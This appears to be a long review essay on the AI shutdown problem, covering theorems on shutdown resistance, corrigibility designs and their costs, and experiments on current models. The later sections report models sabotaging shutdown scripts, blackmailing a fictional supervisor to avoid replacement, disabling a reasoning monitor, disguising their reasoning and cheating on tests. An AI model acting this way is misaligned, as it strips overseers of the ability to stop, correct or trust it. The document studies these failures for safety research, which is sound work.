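Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers that the button stay unpressed, and will reliably try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference. In outline, the proof is that preventing a press, causing one and leaving the button alone lead to the same two outcomes with different probabilities. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, the expected value of trying to prevent a press is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4, or 9.4, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone and 4.6 for trying to cause a press.

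An agent with no preference about when it shuts down would have no reason to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. The theorem assumes that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent that discovers facts might find anything from zero to five of them in either a short life or a long one. For a life of a given length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is exactly indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with four, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that same long life. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, at most six can be ties, and in the other 30 or more the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

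Thornley's third theorem implies that a patient agent will make sacrifices to prevent shutdown, so the time and effort of interfering with its shutdown button may not deter it. Suppose an agent is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. It will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of the 101. More patient agents would sacrifice more, and very impatient agents aren't much use.

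The natural response is to reject the third assumption on the list by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley thinks this can be at most part of a solution, because nobody can yet check that the resulting aversion is general enough or strong enough. If trainers penalise an agent for blocking someone's path to the button, it could learn to avoid only that, and still talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy or get another agent to do the blocking. The aversion might also be too weak to prevent tampering when the agent has an unusually large amount to gain. The coffee robot with a 0.3 penalty for disabling its switch leaves the switch alone when the job is worth one coffee. If the job is worth ten coffees, the robot does better by disabling the switch, which is worth 9.5 − 0.3 = 9.2, compared with 7.6 for leaving it alone.

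### What a request to stop tells the agent

In Thornley's setting, nobody has asked the agent to shut down. Thorstad thinks this matters a great deal, because a preference can depend on whether a command has been given. For example, when his dog picks up something foul on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but once Thorstad tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it.

Thorstad therefore adds a stage in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The agent then chooses what to do about the button. The request is evidence that carrying on may have very bad results. Blocking the button would now also mean defying someone, and an agent that cares about people's preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to that. The off-switch game, an earlier model of a robot that is unsure what its owner wants, relies on the same kind of evidence.

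Suppose the agent values shutting down at 0, carrying on safely at 10 and a catastrophe at −1,000. Before it is asked to shut down, it puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, which makes carrying on worth about 9. If the request raises its estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −40.5, so the agent now prefers to shut down. Thornley's theorem still holds in this case and implies that the agent will try to get its own shutdown button pressed. Thorstad doesn't regard this as a fault when the alternative is a catastrophe.

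A defender can answer that the calculation works only if the agent gives weight to the harm the person fears and thinks the person may know something it doesn't. A chess robot that attaches no value to human life learns from the request only that somebody is about to interrupt its game. Thorstad accepts that his reply doesn't cover agents that are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. But he says that anyone whose argument relies on such agents has to give reasons to expect them, and that failing to obey perfectly is very different from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

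Thorstad and Thornley disagree partly about the burden of proof. Thorstad asks whether the theorem gives us good reason to expect agents to resist, and finds that it needs further assumptions to do so. Thornley asks how we could be sure that an agent won't resist, and finds that we would have to know it violates at least one of his conditions. Both can be right, but Thornley's question is more pressing for someone who has to operate an off-switch.

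### Goals that fit the training equally well

Even without knowing which goals training will produce, we can estimate what share of possible goals would favour staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues did this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) by considering all possible reward functions, which are rules that score each situation an agent could be in. Suppose an agent can settle permanently into any of four situations, one of which is being off. If we shuffle four different scores among them, "off" gets the highest score only a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of the shuffled goals favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that this tendency can arise in any decision process whose choices shift easily when its goal changes, even if it doesn't choose perfectly.

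Thorstad objects that the count depends on how we describe being off. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most agents will go there and stay, so the danger has an easy remedy. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat Dreamland much like being off, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. This seems to me the most damaging objection to counting over all possible goals.

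In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals for which an agent's behaviour during training would have been the best possible, because training shapes an agent's goals. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so its behaviour fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

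Krakovna and Kramar place a trained agent in an entirely new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. The scores that a goal gives to new situations had no effect during training, so the goal will fit the training equally well if we rearrange them. For any goal that favours shutdown, we can swap the score of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can return to repeatedly. The agent collects the shutdown state's score only once but the other state's score many times, so if it gives enough weight to the future, it now does better by carrying on. With n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that avoid it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown, or 90% if n is nine. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits, it will probably avoid shutdown too.

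Thorstad disputes the assumption that the agent's goal is chosen at random. Suppose you come across an unattended pet albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. Even if you have never faced this choice before, the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Thorstad argues that leading AI models also learn general features of situations, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. An agent that has learned to honour requests to stop could do the same in a new setting. Krakovna and Kramar themselves list the random choice of goal as a simplifying assumption. They also list the assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all and that it can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

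Thorstad persuades me that equal likelihood is a poor description of a modern language model, but the argument is still worrying without it. Suppose the goal that favours shutdown has nine counterparts and is 100 times as likely as each of them. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown falls from 90% under equal likelihood to about 8% (9/109). A refinery's emergency shutdown system that failed 8% of the time would only just qualify for the lowest safety integrity level. Every instance of a model also runs on the same weights, so the 8% is closer to the chance that all of them resist in that situation than to the share of them that will.

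Good behaviour in training could also mislead us. Richard Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that a power-seeking system with misaligned goals would behave as people prefer only while it expected supervisors to penalise it otherwise. Such a system could accept every shutdown in training, and more training of the same kind wouldn't expose it. Thorstad replies that the known cases of agents learning the wrong goal fall far short of catastrophe and often involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that the model can recognise the right answer, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do midway through a long task.

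### Stopping ordinary failures

Thorstad's conclusion covers only whether it is difficult to design a competent agent that accepts shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. That question suits his purpose of assessing arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival, but operators mostly need to stop agents for smaller reasons, such as a run of mistaken refunds or a cloud bill that is growing too fast.

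His reply about evidence is weaker in these cases. Suppose the agent again values shutting down at 0 and carrying on safely at 10, but the worst outcome is a corrupted customer database, which it values at −20. A request to stop raises its estimate of the probability of that outcome from 1% to 20%. Carrying on is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4, so the agent still prefers to stay on. The operator may also be stopping it for a reason unrelated to its task, such as needing the computers for something else. Then the request is no evidence against carrying on, and the agent would stop only if it were willing to defer to the operator.

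Thorstad expects an agent to be more likely to honour an urgent request with good reasons than an unexplained announcement in the middle of a task. Most routine stops are more like the unexplained announcement, such as when a circuit breaker trips at a spending limit. Thorstad also doesn't expect critics to deny that, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. For an operator's purposes, that concedes most of what the theorists set out to show. If an agent resists an ordinary stop, though, the operator can usually still use a switch that the agent doesn't control.

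### What would test the argument

The argument that an agent might resist being stopped assumes that it pursues goals over many steps and can tell that a shutdown would interrupt them. A test could give the same shutdown notice to an agent with work left to do and to one that has finished. If only the agent with unfinished work resists, a likely reason is that it can't complete the work once it is shut down. If both resist equally, the cause is probably something else, such as a goal of staying on for its own sake or a misunderstanding of the instructions.

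To resist being stopped, an agent must also still prefer to stay on after it is asked to stop. Researchers can test this by varying who makes the request, how clearly, and whether they give a reason, as some have begun to do with language models. Thorstad's optimism would extend to everyday operations if agents reliably complied with brief, unexplained requests. If they comply only when given a good reason, operators can't rely on automatic stops that need the agent's cooperation.

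Finally, for an agent to resist being stopped, what it learned about shutdown in training must be too narrow or too weak to prevent it. Testers can check for narrowness by giving the agent ways to interfere that its training never covered, such as asking a second agent to do it. They can check for weakness by steadily increasing what the agent gains by staying on and watching whether it starts to interfere. If agents passed both kinds of test, that would be strong evidence against treating all goals compatible with their training as equally likely. Ngo and colleagues' worry is harder to test, because the agent would have to believe that nobody was checking.

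## Agent designs that accept shutdown, and what they cost

If an agent resists shutdown because its goals favour staying on, a designer can try to give it goals that don't. Nate Soares and colleagues described what to aim for in *Corrigibility* (2015). Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote their definition, under which a corrigible agent meets at least four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
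2. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or stop the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents. Those new agents have to be corrigible too.

The earliest proposal, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being shut down. Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 if it carries on and 4 if it shuts down. The designer adds 6 to its score whenever someone tells it to shut down. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the agent gains nothing by preventing the instruction or by provoking it.

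An agent that doesn't care whether the shutdown instruction comes won't prepare for it. Carey and Everitt explain that it plans as if nobody will ever tell it to stop. It has no reason to maintain equipment that is useful only during a shutdown, or to avoid building helper programs that ignore shutdown orders, so it fails the third and fourth requirements. A later version, causal indifference, has the agent look for a plan that works whether or not the instruction comes, while ignoring its own influence on whether it does. This agent does prepare, and it avoids building disobedient helpers. It still has no incentive to keep people properly informed, and people who don't know about a problem won't order a halt.

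### Deferring to someone who may know better

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give an agent an incentive to keep its off-switch working. Their robot aims only to serve one person, but it isn't sure what that person wants. It can take a proposed action immediately, bypassing the person. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

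If the person always judges correctly, they let good actions through and block bad ones, so waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if the probability that it is good is very high.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 5% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20, or 8.5. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 9.5 if they always judge correctly, because they would block the bad action and its value would be 0. If the person instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 20 × e, or 9.5 − 10.5e. This is more than 8.5 only if e is below about 9.5%, so a robot that thinks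 the person is wrong one time in eight will bypass them.

A less confident robot will defer to overseers who make more mistakes. If the action has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being bad, acting at once is worth −2, so switching itself off is better than acting. Waiting is worth 6 − 14e, where e is the overseers' error rate, and is the best option until e reaches about 43%. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, that limit drops to about 2%. An agent that becomes more confident as it becomes more capable will therefore defer less, unless its overseers improve too.

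Sometimes the robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off-switch. But the same reasoning lets a robot overrule a competent adult if it underestimates the adult's judgement. In the researchers' model of human error, people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, which is a more favourable assumption about the overseer than a fixed error rate e.

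The person's decision also has to depend on whether the action is good. If the decision were random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot has less reason to defer to a person if it is too sure of its aims and knows the person is irrational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the 2017 analysis treats an irrational person as someone who minimises their own utility. They instead model a person who reasons sensibly within limits, and prove that a robot can remain under that person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A standard neural network that outputs a single best guess doesn't represent this uncertainty.

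The philosopher Sven Neth gives two further reasons for doubt in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). An agent might not value learning, since the proof that free information never hurts assumes a particular way of making decisions. And an agent that does value learning might not be certain that it will learn what people prefer. Carey and Everitt add that if such an agent starts with mistaken beliefs about people's values, it may ignore the instructions that should correct it. More basically, Hudson (2026) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the agent must already be trying to maximise a person's utility, and that building such an agent is a difficult open problem.

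### Learning from interruptions

Interruptions can also teach an agent to avoid places where people supervise it. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 10 for taking a short corridor and 8 for taking a long one. Half the time, people take over the controls in the short corridor and turn the robot back, so it gets no reward. The average reward for the short corridor is now 5, so the robot may learn to take the long one.

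*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses this problem. According to *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024), the key is to treat an interruption as if the agent had chosen to turn back, rather than as an event in its environment. Q-learning, a standard learning method, already suits this because it scores each move on the assumption that the agent will make its best available move next, so a forced turn doesn't lower the score of entering the short corridor. SARSA, a related method, uses the move that actually came next, so designers have to modify it.

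This solves a problem in training but doesn't work for an agent that understands its off-switch. Hudson notes that the approach works only if the agent's model of the world leaves out both the agent itself and the shutdown signals. An agent with access to its own server has a much fuller model.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt ask what an agent would have to do for a person to be in control. Their example is a very capable chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time people spend talking to it. The chatbot might steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or open a new window when they do. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

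- It is obedient. When the person asks it to shut down, it does, and so do any agents it has created.
- It ensures vigilance. The person always asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be worse for them than stopping.
- It is cautious. On average, shutting it down does no harm.

The last condition closes a loophole. An agent could obey every request and hide nothing, yet still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

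Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions leaves the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, the agent does so, and stopping is harmless.

They also show why obedience matters even when the agent knows what the person wants. The chatbot could manipulate a user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they ask. It would shut down at the right times, but a user who simply wanted it to obey would have no way to make it do so. An agent that is obedient and ensures vigilance doesn't obstruct people in this way when their wishes change, provided they stay vigilant.

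It is hard to build an agent that meets this definition. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is truly good for the person, and a designer who could specify that could build an agent to pursue it directly. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the person, tools that detect lying, and penalties for large or irreversible effects. The definition also permits some manipulation. An agent that cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power could still meet all three conditions, because the overall balance is good. The definition may be most useful to testers, who could apply it without seeing inside the model because it concerns only behaviour.

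### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's theorems about shutdown buttons assume that, for any two prospects, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes an agent that violates this assumption. People violate it too. For example, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefer mint with chips to mint without.

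Thornley's agent has preferences only between possible lives, or "trajectories", of the same length. It may prefer a short life with four paperclips to a short life with three, but has no preference between any short life and any long one, however good or bad they are. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

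Thornley argues that this doesn't mean the agent will choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because real actions only change the odds of how long an agent runs. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can either allow a shutdown or use one paperclip's worth of effort to resist it.

| | Chance of a short life | Paperclips in a short life | Chance of a long life | Paperclips in a long life | Average |
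|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown is better if its life is short (1 paperclip rather than 0) and better if its life is long (3 rather than 2), so the agent always allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lives of different lengths. He compares the agent to a customer whose flavour will be chosen by spinning a wheel, and who won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel if they have no preference between the flavours.

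The paperclip agent allows the shutdown even though its goals are bad for people. Thornley therefore offers the design as a backup in case developers fail to give an agent good goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. He also expects the design to be easier to train, because the length of a run is easy to observe, while deciding what counts as manipulating a user requires a judgement about human preferences.

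The proof requires that resisting shutdown always has some downside for the agent. Neutrality wouldn't stop an agent from cancelling its own shutdown if doing so had no downside. Hudson also objects that the agent gives a long life the same weight whether the chance of one is 90% or one in a million, so after a shutdown command it might keep preparing for a future it almost certainly won't have.

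A forum post, *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, describes a subtler danger. Suppose people would press the button in 50 of 100 possible situations, and that by the agent's standards, 25 of the others would go badly and 25 would go well. The agent could press the button itself in the 25 bad cases and block 25 of the presses people would have made, so that those cases go well instead. The button still gets pressed in 50 cases and the other 50 all go well, but people no longer decide when it gets pressed. Thornley answers in the comments that blocking the button uses up time and energy, so a neutral agent already prefers to leave it alone. He argues that long-term planning can fill in preferences the agent lacks but won't reverse one it already has. This answer also assumes that resisting shutdown takes time or energy.

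### Training for neutrality

Thornley and his collaborators train this lack of preference by rewarding agents for varying their choices. They introduced the method in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, using simple agents that collect coins in a gridworld, a small map of squares. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then applied it to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

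In their gridworlds, the agent shuts down after a set number of steps unless it reaches a button that delays the shutdown. It plays the same map 32 times. In game i, its reward for the coins it collects, as a share of the most available in a life of that length, is multiplied by

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how many times the agent has already chosen this length of life, and k is how many lengths are available. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long life in eight of the first ten games. Choosing it again earns 0.9³, or 73%, of the normal reward, while choosing the short life earns 0.9⁻³, or 137%. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. Its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

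The agent receives two scores. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of the coins available at its chosen length that the agent collects, averaged over its choices.

On unfamiliar maps, the neutral agents scored about 0.75 on both neutrality and usefulness, while agents with an ordinary reward scored near 0 on neutrality. The neutral agents also scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness, depending on the learning algorithm, which surprised the researchers. The ordinary agents did better on the training maps. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from fitting its behavior too closely to the training maps.

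They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions about short and long runs. Before training, Qwen put 99.5% of its probability on the long runs and Llama put 79%. Afterwards, both put close to 50% on the long runs.

The more important test used a kind of question not included in training. As in the paperclip example, the model could raise its expected score by making a longer run more likely, but this lowered its score for each length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the average probability of interfering fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

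The benefit depends on how a developer selects the model's answers. If the developer always takes the most likely answer, interference almost disappears. Before training, interference was the most likely answer on 59% of questions for Qwen and 53% for Llama, and afterwards on fewer than 1% for either. If the developer instead samples answers according to their probabilities, the trained models still interfere about a quarter of the time. Llama also generalized too broadly from its training and became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so was better for every length of life. These were small models answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test larger agents on realistic computer tasks.

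A reply in the comments under the paper concedes that the design doesn't by itself stop an agent from creating helpers that resist shutdown. Exact copies of the agent would be neutral too. A neutral agent also wouldn't spend resources to hide what it was building from people who might shut it down, so those people would have a good chance of noticing.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method changes how an agent scores its actions, and it can start from almost any goal. Suppose a robot has to reach a target by crossing a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the requests. Going straight to the target and refusing any request scores 10, taking the detour to the button scores 9 because it takes longer, and going straight and accepting requests scores 6. The robot will go straight and refuse. If its designers forbid refusals, it will take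 the detour. If they reward it enough for accepting shutdowns, it may stay near the tile to try to trigger one.

Hudson first gives the robot a reliable way to refuse any request without penalty, which leaves it no reason to use other ways of avoiding shutdown, such as the detour. The designer then scores each route by what it would be worth if the robot refused, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus for accepting, say 0.1. Going straight and accepting now scores 10.1, going straight and refusing scores 10, and the detour scores at most 9.1, so the robot goes straight and accepts.

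The agent receives a score for an action when it chooses the action, before the action takes effect, and later scores don't affect its choice. It therefore has no future score to protect. It plans well because the score includes predictions of the action's effects.

Hudson proves that, until a request arrives, the transformed agent performs as well on its original goal as the original agent would. The proof assumes that an action's effects don't depend on the goal behind it, and that the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to which goals the agent has. In a gridworld experiment, the transformed agent usually behaved as intended, while agents given any of several more conventional rewards almost never did. In a second experiment, giving the agent a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation.

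Hudson also tried the idea on three language models. The models had to write code that passed a set of tests, but they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they were also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost none.

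The prompt spelled out the transformed goal, so the experiment partly measures how well these models follow instructions. Hudson expects that training a model on the goal would make the behaviour more robust, but has not tried this with language models. Although the transformation makes an agent accept being stopped, it doesn't fix the behaviour that makes people want to stop it, and the models kept cheating 92% of the time.

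This design shares a weakness with Thornley's, because an agent has no firm reason to avoid blocking shutdown requests when doing so takes no effort. Hudson recommends building the shutdown channel so that disrupting it always takes some effort. An extended version covers new agents that the first one creates, but assumes the designer can list every action that would create a disobedient one. It is also clearly risky to build a perfect refusal mechanism and rely on training to stop the agent from using it.

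### Who pays the safety tax

Thorstad argues that some of these designs carry a high safety tax, and that their designers haven't shown that the danger justifies it. His example is a neutral agent in a gridworld, which runs for two steps, or for five if it presses the delay button. One policy takes the nearby coin before shutdown, and the other presses the button and collects both coins. Both policies get the maximum score for usefulness because each collects everything it can in the steps it has. A perfectly neutral agent chooses between them at random.

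If the nearby coin is worth 2 and the distant one 4, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 6, while the neutral agent averages 4. If the distant coin is worth 98, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 51. Thorstad notes that the loss can grow without limit as the longer life becomes more lucrative. With only two possible lengths, though, the loss stays below half of what the ordinary agent collects.

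He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off having kept the money. This person ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Refusing is a mistake for an owner who would rather pay and keep the windscreen intact than save the money and have it smashed. The neutral agent has no such preference for a long life with more coins over a short life with fewer, so its reasoning contains no error. This is a good defence of the agent's logic, but the user, who bears the loss, may well prefer more coins.

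Thornley's better answer is that an agent rarely chooses between options with fixed shutdown times, because nearly everything it does leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. He argues that a neutral agent then pursues its goals much as you might if you were certain you couldn't affect when you would die. It plans and makes investments, but uses no resources to delay shutdown.

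How much usefulness an agent loses would then depend on how much of its job consists of keeping itself running. A coding assistant that someone else hosts might lose very little, while a robot on a long unattended mission could lose a great deal, because it would have no reason of its own to spend time recharging if a flat battery counts as a shutdown. Cullen and colleagues accept that their usefulness score differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, and plan to measure usefulness in the ordinary sense. They did find that neutral agents needed no more training than ordinary ones to become useful by their measure, but the amount of training needed is separate from the loss of usefulness described here.

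This drawback doesn't affect every design equally. Hudson's transformed agent would press the delay button and collect both coins unless someone asked it to stop, so it avoids this loss, though it depends on accurate predictions. Deference has a different drawback. In the off-switch example, waiting for a perfect overseer is worth only 1 more than acting at once, so if each consultation costs more than 1 in delay or wages, the robot does better to act without waiting.

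### Written rules for commercial models

Developers of commercial language models use a more direct method. They write rules for how a model should behave and train it on them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of those legitimately responsible for an AI system to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object, and may decline work it considers unethical, but it should not resist through deception, sabotage or escape. Anthropic wants this to hold even when Claude is confident that resisting would be right, and accepts that the rule could lead to a worse outcome when Claude is correct.

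Anthropic's rule is meant to apply however sure Claude is of itself. The robot in the off-switch game has no such rule, and when it was 99% sure of itself, it deferred only to an overseer who was wrong less than about 2% of the time. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, barred a model from pursuing goals of its own beyond its instructions, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown.

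Benavoli and colleagues mathematically formalize a rule that nothing can outweigh. Their agent first compares its options on whether they comply with a shutdown instruction, and considers everything else only to break ties. Unlike the coffee robot's penalty for tampering, this priority holds however valuable the job is. But its strictness causes trouble when the agent is uncertain. If any reduction in the chance of disobeying outranks all other work, an agent could spend its whole day checking whether it had missed a message. A usable rule would need some threshold below which the agent ignores the chance of disobeying.

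Benavoli and colleagues also identify a problem with a common way of training language models, in which people repeatedly choose the better of two answers. People must choose even when they can't rank the answers, and they may choose differently the next time. This inconsistency makes them look less rational to the model than they are. In the off-switch game, the robot has less reason to obey an overseer who looks irrational. Letting people say that they can't compare two answers would remove this source of false evidence.

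Whatever the method, acceptance of shutdown has to carry over from testing to use. Gunter and colleagues prove that it can when the change is small. For near-optimal agents, a slightly different setting raises the upper limit on the average time to shut down by less than one step. For systems like language models, they prove a limit on how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as inputs drift away from those in the tests. The result for near-optimal agents has an exception, which they call "playing dead". If the new setting contains a state that is almost identical to being off but that the agent can leave, even a tiny change can undo the good behaviour. An example would be an agent that closed its program but left behind a scheduled task to restart it.

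## What current models do when told to stop

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules against their models resisting shutdown, but the rules don't show how a model will behave. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by interrupting models in the middle of tasks. The results depend heavily on how the researchers word the interruption and what the model is doing at the time.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

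Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known experiment in 2025 and published it the next year as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. In Thorstad's description, a model works through a list of maths questions, running a short command to get each one. Partway through, a notice warns that running the command again will start a script that shuts the model down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions, which it could do by disabling the script.

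The researchers tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials, and Perez reports that some models sabotaged the script in up to 97% of runs. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when their instructions didn't cover shutdown. When the user's message asked them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the message also told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, its rate fell to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the researchers gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

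One explanation is that these models tend to keep themselves running, but a strong enough order to allow shutdown overrides that tendency. Another is that the instructions to finish the problems and to allow shutdown conflicted, and it was unclear which took priority.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested the second explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure, counting the model as compliant only if its very next action was to run the shutdown command. With no instruction about shutdown, it complied 7% of the time. The other 93% included a lot of fairly innocent behaviour, such as trying to submit its answers early or save its results. Warning the model in advance that it should allow a shutdown raised compliance to 84%. When the researchers also wrote that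 shutdown took precedence over everything else, and explained that complying meant running the command, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all 1,000 runs in which they added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

In their most informative experiment, they restored the original, unclear instructions and moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. Compliance rose from 7% to 100%. A model trying to stay on for its own sake should have resisted in both cases, so unfinished work is a much better explanation for the resistance.

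A critic commenting on the post wasn't reassured, because the classic argument for shutdown resistance predicts this behaviour. An agent with work to finish has a reason to stay on. The critic thinks explicit instructions currently outweigh that reason, but that developers can't write one for every harmful shortcut a more capable agent might find. One of the researchers replied that obstructing a shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from a general tendency to stay on, and that the experiment no longer provides evidence of the general tendency.

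They largely agree about what the models did. Even the narrow kind of resistance is a problem for someone trying to stop an agent, because people usually interrupt agents that still have work left. The perfect scores also don't rule out rare failures. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Google DeepMind also found that its own clarified instructions worked better than Palisade's in the same environment, so an operator can't assume that any clear-sounding instruction will work.

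### Blackmail, and what later models do

In another 2025 experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's emails. A model could work out from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Leading models did so in 79% to 96% of runs, according to Perez. The study covered 16 models, and models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases when misbehaving was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals, according to Willison, a software developer who summarised it.

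The scenario is contrived, with a secret and a deadline placed where the model would find them, but Anthropic still treated the blackmail as a real fault in its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace it to the Claude 4 models' safety training, nearly all of which was chat without tools and so taught the models little about how to behave as agents. They think the model took the emails for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters in the fiction it had learned from.

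Training the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the values behind the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice worked about as well, using a small fraction of the training text.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Thornley warned about this kind of narrow learning when he doubted that developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button.

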